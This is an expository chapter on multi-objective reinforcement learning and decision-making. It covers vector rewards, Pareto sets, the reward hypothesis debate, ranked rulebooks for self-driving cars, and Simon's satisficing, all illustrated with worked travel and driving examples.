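The researchers who simulated policies for allocating livers kept their objectives separate and left the final choice to policymakers. *Multi-objective* methods do the same in planning and reinforcement learning. The program keeps a separate total for each objective, and someone weighs the totals against each other after seeing what is possible.

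### Rewards as lists of numbers

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a journey across a city. The traveller cares about time, cost, comfort and reliability. A car may be faster and more comfortable than the underground, but it costs more and can get stuck in traffic.

In ordinary reinforcement learning each step earns one number. Here it earns a *vector*, a list with one number per objective. If a bus ride takes 15 minutes and costs £2, its reward for time and cost is (−15, −2). A 25-minute train ride for £6 adds (−25, −6), so the whole journey scores (−40, −8). Since delays vary from day to day, the value of a policy $\pi$ is an average over the journeys it might produce:

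$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{r}_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the vector of rewards at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as for the office robot.

Any two policies can be ranked when their values are single numbers, but vector values give only a partial ordering, because one policy may be faster and another cheaper. A *utility function* $u$ makes every pair comparable by turning each vector into one number that measures how much the traveller likes the result. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. Others are non-linear, such as one in which the tenth minute of delay matters far more than the first.

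A designer who knows $u$ can apply it before learning and train a single policy. Otherwise the program can learn a set of policies, and the traveller applies $u$, on paper or in her head, when she picks one.

### When it pays to choose later

Choosing weights before learning means guessing what they will do. Doubling the weight on a power station's output doesn't double the output. Designers usually adjust the weights until the result looks right, a routine Hayes and colleagues call "semi-blind". The driving teams in the 2021 review followed it too. Designers can also stop adjusting too early. One team trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly, on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several utility functions on the same task and found better policies.

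Sometimes the weights on the objectives become known too late to plan with them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical public transport system that should cut both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator pays for pollution by buying credits on a market. But the price of credits changes daily, and planning a whole network may take longer than a day. The operator can instead compute, in advance, a set of plans that includes a best plan for every possible price, and look up the right one each morning.

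A commuter's weights change too. She may put up with a slow, cheap route on most days but not on the morning of an important meeting. If the program has already learned policies for both cases, she can switch at once. Users of the Gigaflow driving policy can switch in the same way.

In other cases people can't state their weights at all. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would speed up journeys but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could price the view by measuring how far house prices fall, but the researchers argue that weighing such hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The interviews with travellers and travel agents support this argument, since many preferences emerged only when people saw the available options.

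Separate totals also make a decision easier to question. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. A program with one score can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. A program with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot's estimate of the risk to the dog was wrong or whether it gave that risk a different weight than she would have.

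### The trip that no weight selects

One might hope to get the same set of options by trying every possible weight in a weighted sum and collecting the winners. The table of three trips shows why this can fail. Trip A costs £300 for 4 days, trip B £450 for 5 days and trip C £600 for 7 days. With a day worth *v* pounds, the scores are

$$A = 4v - 300, \qquad B = 5v - 450, \qquad C = 7v - 600$$

A beats B whenever *v* is below 150, and C beats B whenever *v* is above 75. Every value of *v* is below 150 or above 75, so no value of *v* makes B win. B comes closest at *v* = 100, where it scores 50 and A and C both score 100.

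Yet B is Pareto-efficient, because A is shorter and C is more expensive. It is the obvious choice for a traveller who has £500 and wants at least five days away, but a program that sweeps through the weights would never show it to her. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner with the same problem. Two sites each yield a lot of one mineral, and a third yields a little of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices makes it the most valuable.

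The policies the program should keep therefore depend on what the designer knows about the traveller's utility function. A *coverage set* contains a best policy for every utility function she might have. If the designer knows that she uses a weighted sum of money and days, A and C are enough. If the designer knows only that she likes to pay less and stay longer, the set must also include B. It is then the *Pareto set* or *Pareto front*, which contains every Pareto-efficient option (only one of any options with identical values is needed).

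Mixing the trips can change the answer again. Someone who takes trip A in two years out of three and trip C in the third averages £400 and 5 days a year. Taking B every year gives the same number of days but costs £450. A traveller who is willing to mix and cares only about averages can therefore do without B. Hayes and colleagues point out that, more generally, if a program may choose at random and its utility function is applied to the averages and rises with each objective, it needs only mixtures of the policies that are best under some weighted sum.

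But the average doesn't help a traveller who has £500 and is planning only one holiday. If she picks at random, she has a one-in-three chance of getting a trip she can't afford. Hayes and colleagues give more serious examples, such as choosing a patient's medicine at random, or running a reservoir by a policy that does well on average but sometimes floods the town.

### Averaging before or after judging

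The same issue arises without deliberate randomness, because journey times vary on their own. Suppose the traveller has 45 minutes to get to work. A variable route takes 20 or 60 minutes with equal chance, and a steady route always takes 44. Let $u$ be 1 if the journey takes at most 45 minutes and 0 otherwise.

| Route | Average time | Utility of the average time | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
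| Variable | 40 minutes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steady | 44 minutes | 1 | 1 |

If she averages first and then applies $u$, both routes pass, and the variable one even looks slightly better because its average is lower. If she applies $u$ to each journey and then averages, the steady route is clearly better, because the variable one makes her late every other day. In symbols, with $\mathbf{G}$ for the total reward of one journey, the two standards are

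$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Researchers call them *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*. They rank policies the same way when $u$ is a weighted sum, so the distinction doesn't arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. For other utility functions, they can favour different policies.

The right standard depends on how the traveller will use the policy. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if she is early on others, so her average journey time matters. If her employer fines her for each late arrival, the time of each journey matters. Likewise, for a patient who will go through a treatment only once, the individual outcome matters, not the average.

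Judging each journey separately makes learning harder. Suppose the traveller reaches an interchange where a bus always takes 20 minutes and a taxi takes 10 or 40 with equal chance. With 25 minutes left she should take the bus, which will arrive in time, but with only 15 left the bus will be late, so she should take the taxi. Her best choice therefore depends on how much time she has already used. Standard algorithms look for the best action in each situation without considering the rewards already collected, so they can't make this distinction unless the designer includes the time used in the description of the situation. Doing the same for money, comfort and every other objective can make the number of situations unmanageable.

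### Is one reward always enough?

Some researchers deny that any of this requires more than one reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, go further and hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. They accept that a task can have several objectives, but hold that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised method and expect a solution to the general problem to cover the special cases.

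Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards are the more general case. A single reward is a vector of length one, so a method that handles vectors also handles single rewards, while the reverse isn't true. They add that weighted sums miss options like trip B, and that an agent that has seen only one combined number lacks the information to adapt when its user's priorities change.

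Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single reward signal could combine all of an animal's drives. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. This argument is weaker than the others, because a single reward can depend on the animal's condition. Food could earn a small reward after a meal and a large one after two days without eating. So the existence of separate drives doesn't show that a single reward couldn't produce the same behaviour.

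Whether such a number exists is a mathematical question, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the exact conditions. They take a goal to be a set of preferences over *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it leads to are always preferable. The preferences must meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness included, and a fifth about time. Consider any first step $t$ and two ways that things might go on afterwards. The fifth axiom requires that putting $t$ in front of both multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whatever the two continuations are. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there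 is a reward $r$ for each step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$.

The first four axioms are enough to write the value of a history as a sum of rewards, if we define each reward as the change in $u$ that a step causes. But such a reward may depend on everything that happened before that step. The fifth axiom allows a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

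One counterexample that Bowling and colleagues take from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) can be restated as a commute. A traveller is equally happy to go out by train and return by bus, or to go out by bus and return by train, but she dislikes using the same transport both ways. Suppose each of the four possible legs has a fixed reward. The two mixed journeys together include each leg once, and so do the two unmixed journeys, so both pairs have the same total reward. The mixed journeys therefore can't both score higher than both unmixed ones. If the program remembers how she travelled out, the reward for the return leg can depend on it, which removes the difficulty.

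The same analysis applies to the commuter with 45 minutes. If she wants the best chance of being on time each day, she is maximising an expected utility, so her preferences satisfy the first four axioms. If the program also observes the clock, they satisfy the fifth as well, and a reward of 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise expresses her goal exactly.

Suppose instead that she wants the cheapest way to travel with an *average* time of at most 45 minutes. She can take a train (44 minutes, £10), a bus (60 minutes, £2) or a taxi (20 minutes, £20). She prefers the train to the bus, because the bus breaks the limit. Now suppose she takes a taxi on half of her days and either the train or the bus on the rest. The train and taxi average 32 minutes and £15, and the bus and taxi average 40 minutes and £11. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the bus and taxi, which are cheaper. Mixing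 the train and the bus with the same third option has reversed her preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit on an average violates continuity. No single reward can represent preferences that violate these axioms, even with a clock or a better memory.

Skalse and Abate put the point more bluntly in a 2022 workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The fuller version, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), proves that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective standard, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the ranking of any standard that no weighted sum can match. The result assumes that the single reward uses the same situations, actions and discounting as the original problem, and that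 the standard judges policies by their average totals of the original rewards.

One standard that Skalse and Abate show a single reward cannot express, except in degenerate cases, is making the worst-served objective as good as possible. Suppose two people share a car, and one plan gives them 10 points and 0 while another gives them 0 and 10. Under either plan, the worse-off person gets nothing. Tossing a coin to choose the plan gives each person an average of 5, so this standard ranks the coin toss above both plans. With a single reward, the expected total of the coin toss always lies between the totals of the two plans, so it can never exceed both.

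Skalse and Abate prove two further limits. The first concerns caution about risk. Many people would rather have a sure 5 points than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this preference with a utility function that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reshape the totals in this way for all conceivable trajectories. The second limit concerns what an agent *could* do, as in the instruction to always remain able to return to the start. A designer who knows the map can penalise the places from which there is no way back, but no single reward expresses the instruction on every map.

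Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it puts all policies in the right order, including bad ones. Under the weaker requirement that one chosen policy come out best, a Markov reward always exists if that policy depends only on the current situation and involves no randomness. They defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy, so a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This seems right for driving, where the 2021 review found rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car. But an ordering may fail their test because of a few policies that no training run would produce, and they leave open how much a designer loses by using the nearest single reward.

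The two sets of results are compatible because a single reward can express any goal that meets the five axioms, and several reasonable goals don't meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights the completeness axiom, since anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals with incommensurable parts. Bowling and colleagues' theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, takes the preferences as given.

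### Long lists and the choice at the end

Keeping the objectives apart can leave an enormous number of efficient options. Suppose a road has ten toll points. At the first, a driver can pay 1p or lose 1 second, at the next 2p or 2 seconds, then 4p or 4 seconds, and so on. There are 1,024 ways to drive this road, and all of them are Pareto-efficient, because every second saved costs exactly one penny. Each additional toll point doubles the number. A weighted sum would usually select one of two extremes, paying everywhere or paying nowhere. The other options are optimal only if a second is valued at exactly a penny, in which case all the options tie.

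Adding objectives usually makes the list even longer. Trip C ruled out the 6-day, £650 trip, but that trip goes back on the list if the traveller also cares about comfort and it has the better hotel. A new objective removes an option only if another option ties with it on every existing objective.

*Multi-Objective Search* (Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) reports that large road networks can have thousands of efficient routes between two points, and that most algorithms scale poorly beyond two or three objectives. Even checking whether a given route is efficient is hard in general. Recent work has made exact search much faster, especially with two objectives, partly by checking more quickly whether one route beats another. A method from 2025 divides the work among many processors and speeds up almost in proportion to their number.

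Another remedy is to keep a smaller set that comes close to every efficient route. With a tolerance of 10%, a route of 44 minutes for £5.50 can stand in for one of 40 minutes for £5. This guarantee applies to each objective separately, so it does not require a single best route. Earlier methods of this kind were often impractical on maps with about 10,000 junctions, and newer ones save time by grouping routes with similar values for each objective.

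Multi-objective journey planning is already in everyday use. Salzman and colleagues give the example of OpenTripPlanner 2, which combines public transport with walking, cycling and hired vehicles. It runs nationwide in Norway and Finland and produces about 40,000 trip plans on a typical weekday in Portland, Oregon. Chemists have used the same approach to find several ways of making a molecule for a person to compare and choose from.

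A list is less useful while a program is still learning, because no one can stop to choose between thousands of training attempts, so developers of language models still combine objectives into one number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which look up information before they answer. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus 0.25 times a score from 0 to 1 for progress in finding the right material. The weight is small enough that a perfect answer always ranks above a worthless one, however well the search went. The search score also gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a question have equally good answers. But it can change the ranking when answers are closer in quality. An answer worth 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75 in total, which is more than an answer worth 0.7 gets after a search that made no progress. Before training,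 the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and checked how each one changed the rankings. This is a better way to choose a weight than looking at the finished model and guessing again, though it doesn't show how much a good search ought to count.

Somebody has to choose from the list of routes, and Hayes and colleagues see this as an advantage because the choice passes from the engineers to the people it affects. A person can't read through thousands of routes, so the program has to narrow them down. One method is to show the user a few options at a time, ask which she prefers and build up an estimate of her utility function from the answers. Salzman and colleagues consider such questioning underexplored in route search. It also presupposes that she has a utility function to estimate, but a traveller who has to pick between two incommensurable routes has no single number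 in mind for each. Roijers and colleagues take the opposite view, that choosing a policy always collapses its values into one number, if only implicitly in the user's thoughts.

The engineers still decide which objectives the program measures, and they can choose badly. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system that treats a city's pollution as one objective. When users look at a map of the results, they see high pollution around a school. The existing list of options may not include one that fixes this, because the program never measured pollution around the school separately. The engineers have to split the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for places such as schools and hospitals, and compute the list again.

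## Driving rules ranked by priority

A person planning a journey can browse a list of efficient routes, but a car in traffic must choose immediately. A *priority ordering* lets it do so without weighting the objectives. The designer ranks the objectives, and a lower one matters only when options tie on all the higher ones. This is also called a *lexicographic* ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on.

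### Rulebooks

The best-known version for driving comes from the self-driving car company nuTonomy. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a *rule* as a function $r$ that gives each trajectory $x$ a number $r(x) \geq 0$ for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. They advise against scoring rules as simply kept or broken, because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. If the speed-limit rule measures the time spent above 45 km/h, a speeding car can still improve its score by slowing down.

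A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher one:

$$x \succsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Here $r' > r$ means that $r'$ ranks above $r$.

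Suppose a delivery van blocks a car's lane, and a cyclist has stopped beside the van to talk to its driver. The van will leave in two minutes. The car can wait, cross the solid center line, or stay on its own side and squeeze past the cyclist.

| Option | Collisions | Gap to cyclist (metres short of 1.5) | Solid line (metres over) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
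| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the rules rank in the order of the columns, with collisions first. All three options tie on collisions. Squeezing past is worse than the other two on the gap, so it is eliminated. Waiting beats crossing on the solid-line rule, so the car waits. The delay doesn't affect the choice, so the car would still wait if the van were staying for two hours.

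If the last two rules are swapped, so that delay ranks above the solid line, the car crosses the line. Squeezing past is ruled out as before, and crossing delays the car by 20 seconds, compared with 120 for waiting. Censi and colleagues made a similar swap in the planning software of a test car. Getting past a stopped vehicle was the top rule in both versions. The planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked second and passed closer to the vehicle when lane-keeping ranked second.

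If the designer ranks both the solid line and the delay below the gap, but neither above the other, waiting and crossing are each better than squeezing past, and neither is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, because a rulebook treats trajectories as equal only if they score the same on every rule, so they are incommensurable. Censi and colleagues welcome unranked pairs because they leave manufacturers free to settle details that nobody cares about. But an unranked pair might equally reflect a hard choice, and the rulebook doesn't record which it is.

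Developers then refine the rulebook until it ranks everything. They can rank a pair of unranked rules, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an earlier judgment that one trajectory is better than another. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the ranking and leave the rest to manufacturers. Rules of equal rank can still be weighted against each other, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the ordinary weighted sum as the case where every rule has equal rank.

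### Choosing the ranking

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion. They want public debate and national regulation to settle the ones that affect safety and liability. One of their experiments shows why these priorities matter. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of the car, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first case.

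The right ranking can also depend on who is driving. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

A designer who compares every pair of $n$ rules must make $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 91 for 14 rules and 19,900 for 200. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use in 2019 and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. They suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which avoids most of the comparisons.

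### Comparing a rulebook with people's judgements

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a ranking of driving rules matches what people consider reasonable driving. The researchers simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes. Sixty-five experienced drivers, recruited online, watched pairs of videos of the same scene and picked the more reasonable drive. They made 40,560 choices covering 1,682 pairs. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each drive, and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer.

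Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs unranked, so the researchers added a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data) to rank them. They also trained other methods on the same 14 violation scores.

| Method | Agreement with the right answers |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it ranks | 78.9% |
| Rulebook with decision tree, on all pairs | 78.4% |
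| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

Logistic regression is the model here most like a weighted driving reward, since it compares weighted sums of the violations. Although its weights were learned from the data, it did not beat the experts' ranking by more than the margin of error. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched the annotators more closely but is much harder to explain.

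The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators ranked hitting the vehicle as better, but logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. In another pair, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, so it ranked the close pass as better, but all 14 annotators chose the drive that strayed over. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it is below a threshold learned from data.

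The study covered a narrow range of driving, with no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users didn't react to the car. Annotators couldn't always see whether a collision had occurred. The study also estimated a single score for each drive, which assumes completeness, meaning that any two drives can be compared. The answers it treated as correct therefore could never include a pair that people found incommensurable.

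### A car that never sets off

In the example with the van, all three options tied on collisions because the rule counted only actual crashes, but a real planner has to work with probabilities. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 million when the car waits and 5 in 10 million when it crosses the line, a planner that puts collision risk first will wait however long the van stays, under either ranking of the other rules. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a car leaves a standstill. A car that followed the strict ranking would therefore stay parked whenever parking was even slightly safer than driving.

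Under a strict ranking, no number of successful trips makes up for one crash in the indifference test for driving rewards. The reward functions in the 2021 review had the opposite problem and penalized crashes too little. A strict ranking also violates the continuity axiom. Staying parked is worse than a safe trip and better than a crash, so the axiom requires some gamble between the trip and the crash to be exactly as good as staying parked. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than staying parked. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) takes its hierarchy from rulebooks but turns it into weights. It doesn't give progress the lowest weight, to avoid training a car that stands still.

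*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) considers a program that learns from experience, estimating each option's average reward from noisy results. If two options are exactly equal on the top objective, no amount of data can confirm the tie. The program can therefore never be sure that the second objective should decide, even though it can find out which option is better on that objective.

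A strict ranking also can't always be turned into a single score. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954. Suppose a function assigned a number to every combination of risk and delay, with higher numbers for better combinations. At each level of risk, a delay of 10 seconds would score higher than a delay of 20 seconds, with an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different levels of risk can't overlap, because every option with less risk must score above every option with more. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. But one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for the points on a continuous scale such as risk. So no such function exists.

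The proof applies only to continuous scales. If the rules take only finitely many values, a single number can represent the ranking. With risk in ten steps and delay in whole seconds up to 999, an engineer can multiply the risk step by 1,000, add the delay and choose the lowest total. One step of risk then always outweighs any delay. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to plan a car's path. The method rounds each violation to a limited number of levels and combines the levels into one number, with the highest-ranked rule in the leading position, so that standard planning software can minimise it.

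### Tolerances and thresholds

Rounding makes the ranking easier to compute but also changes it, because two risks in the same step tie and the next rule can decide. The other repairs also create ties. A *threshold* treats a rule as satisfied once the violation is small enough. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks trajectories only by which rules they satisfy, much as TripScore ranks plans by whether they pass its format and common-sense checks. A *tolerance* ignores small differences between options. With a tolerance of 5 in 10 million, waiting and crossing tie on collision risk, and the car crosses the line if the rule about delay ranks above the rule about the line.

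Someone has to choose the tolerance, which means deciding how much extra risk the car may take to save time. The ranking was meant to avoid that kind of judgement. A tolerance is also cruder than a weight, because it allows the same extra risk whether the car saves two minutes or two seconds.

Tolerances can make the ranking circular. Suppose the car can also cross the line briskly, with a risk of 9 in 10 million and a delay of 10 seconds. Crossing slowly beats waiting because it saves time and their risks differ by only 4 in 10 million, which is within the tolerance. Crossing briskly beats crossing slowly for the same reason. But waiting beats crossing briskly because their risks differ by 8 in 10 million, so no option is an optimum. The planner can break the circle by choosing the fastest option whose risk is within the tolerance of the safest one, which is crossing slowly. But if waiting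 becomes impossible, crossing slowly becomes the safest option, and the same method selects crossing briskly. Rounding risks to fixed steps avoids this problem, but then two nearly identical risks on either side of a step count as different.

### Ranked rules against weighted costs

The 2024 review recommended rulebooks as a way to rank objectives without thresholds. Some of the same researchers later added a tolerance in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026). They explain that under strict priority a car might stay where it is, giving up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance. They trained a driver to rank safety first, then risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort, and compared it with drivers trained on a weighted sum of the same terms. The table gives the percentage of successful drives across unfamiliar simulated junctions without traffic lights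 or signs.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, larger network | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| 0.75 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 63.7 |

With the smaller tolerance, the ranked driver did better at every traffic density. With the larger tolerance, it did worse than the bigger weighted network in the densest traffic, so the benefit depends on tuning the tolerance. The researchers report no tolerance below 0.2, so the results don't show how small it can get before the car starts to stall. Another driver learned the objectives separately but averaged them when choosing an action. It succeeded in only 39.1% of drives in the densest traffic, so learning the objectives separately doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

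The comparison used one set of weights, from the group's own earlier work, and only three training runs per method. Better weights might narrow the gap. Even the best driver using ranked rules was far from safe. It collided in 35% of drives in the densest traffic, compared with 54% for the basic weighted sum.

Engineers who need quick decisions may prefer to approximate a strict ranking with weights. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. A strict ranking would require solving a separate problem for each tier, ten times a second. The paper's method instead solves a single problem in which each tier has a much larger weight than the one below it, typically in 28 milliseconds. It also records how far it breaks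 each rule, so an engineer can check afterwards.

Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a priority bias, because a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small breach of a safety rule. The penalties grow with the square of the violation, so tiny breaches add very little and are in effect tolerated. Suppose safety has a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1. Coming a centimetre too close to a parked car then adds a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, while exceeding the comfort limit by 2 units adds 4, so the car passes a centimetre too close rather than exceed the comfort limit.

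On 150 recorded traffic scenes, this program complied with 16 safety and traffic rules almost as well as the human drivers in the recordings, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, by 2.3 points on speed limits and 2.9 points on staying off surfaces not meant for driving. These figures compare the program only with people, so they don't show whether a program using a strict ranking would have driven better.

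## Setting a target that is good enough

A planner with a threshold on a driving rule ignores violations below a set size. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already presented a general account of choice based on thresholds. In his example, someone selling a house sets the lowest price she will accept each day, say $15,000. If any offers beat it, she takes the highest. Otherwise, she keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. She starts high and gradually adjusts her price in response to offers until somebody meets it.

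This is satisficing, and her price on a given day is her *aspiration level*, a term that Simon took from psychology.

### What the seller does not need to know

The seller could try to calculate the best price instead. Simon shows that the best price to set today equals the average amount she can expect if she doesn't sell today and sets all her later prices optimally. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and she must take whatever comes on the third day. That last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of the second day's offers are above $15,000 and average $17,500. The other half of the time, she waits and gets $15,000 on average. Her average from the second day onwards is therefore $16,250, which is the best price to set on the first day.

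The calculation is short, but to do it the seller needs to know the probability of every possible offer on every later day. Under Simon's rule, she only has to check whether today's offer meets her price.

Someone looking for a good option can also stop searching much earlier than someone looking for the best. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ sequences. When he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

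One objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 for a house both count as satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive one after another, so the seller has to answer the first before she knows whether the second will come. Sorting prices into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" may also be a fair approximation when extra money above a certain level matters little to her.

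The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. Pollock's satisficing robot had a threshold fixed at 9. If Simon's chooser started with that threshold and found nothing worth more than 8, it would eventually lower the threshold or look for options it hadn't considered. Simon describes a persistent chooser as one that widens the search more readily than it lowers the threshold.

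### Several levels at once

Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no common measure for them. Simon's rule is to set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets them all.

The same rule works on the table of three trips, where A costs £300 for 4 days, B £450 for 5 days and C £600 for 7 days. Only B meets the target of "at most £500 and at least 5 days", and no weighted sum of cost and days would select it. The traveller says how much she can spend and how long she wants to be away, without having to say what a day is worth to her.

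If she instead set the levels at no more than £400 and at least 5 days, none of the three trips would qualify. All three would qualify at no more than £600 and at least 4 days, but the levels wouldn't rank them. Simon suggests that someone who examines options one by one takes the first satisfactory one, and that moving the levels will usually leave few candidates.

Taking the first satisfactory option can mean missing a better one. A fourth trip of 5 days for £490 would also pass, although B is just as long and costs £40 less. A traveller who sees the fourth trip first will book it. She could remove such trips before applying her levels, but she would have to look at the whole list to do so.

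### Is it only optimising with search costs?

Many economists think satisficing is ordinary optimising by someone who counts the cost of searching. Suppose each further day costs the seller $200, offers again fall evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and she can wait as long as she likes. If she has an offer of $18,000, waiting a day gives her a 20% chance of a better one, which would be $1,000 higher on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $200, the same as the cost. Her best policy is to accept the first offer of $18,000 or more, which is also what a satisficer with a target of $18,000 would do.

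Simon anticipated this. He writes that if the chooser can measure both the results and the cost of finding options in money, the two can be combined to give an optimal degree of persistence in the search. His central claim is that people generally don't know those costs and, when a result has several parts, have no weights for comparing them. He treats how to act sensibly within these limits as a different question from how someone without them would act.

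The difference matters when the seller is wrong about the market. If no buyer will ever pay more than $17,000, a seller who holds out for $18,000 pays $200 a day forever, while Simon's seller lowers her price. A more sophisticated optimiser would also revise her estimate of the market, but she would need a probability for every market she might be in and would have to decide how long to spend on the calculation. For a single quantity with known odds and costs, the economists seem to be right, and a satisficer at best imitates the optimal policy. Their argument doesn't extend to the traveller who can't convert days into money, because she has no total from which to subtract the cost of searching.

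In *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011), Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso defended a form of satisficing as the right standard for choices under deep uncertainty, where nobody can put probabilities on what may happen. Under *robust satisficing*, a decision-maker decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that would still deliver it if their estimates were badly wrong.

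A traveller must reach the airport within 60 minutes. She estimates 35 minutes by car and 50 by train. She has no idea how likely disruption is, but thinks anything that delays the train by 1 minute would delay the car by 5. The train can run 10 minutes late and still get her there on time. The same disruption would add 50 minutes to the drive, and she can spare only 25. The train is therefore the more robust choice, although she estimates that the car is 15 minutes faster. If she had to arrive within 45 minutes, the train would be too slow even without disruption, and she should drive.

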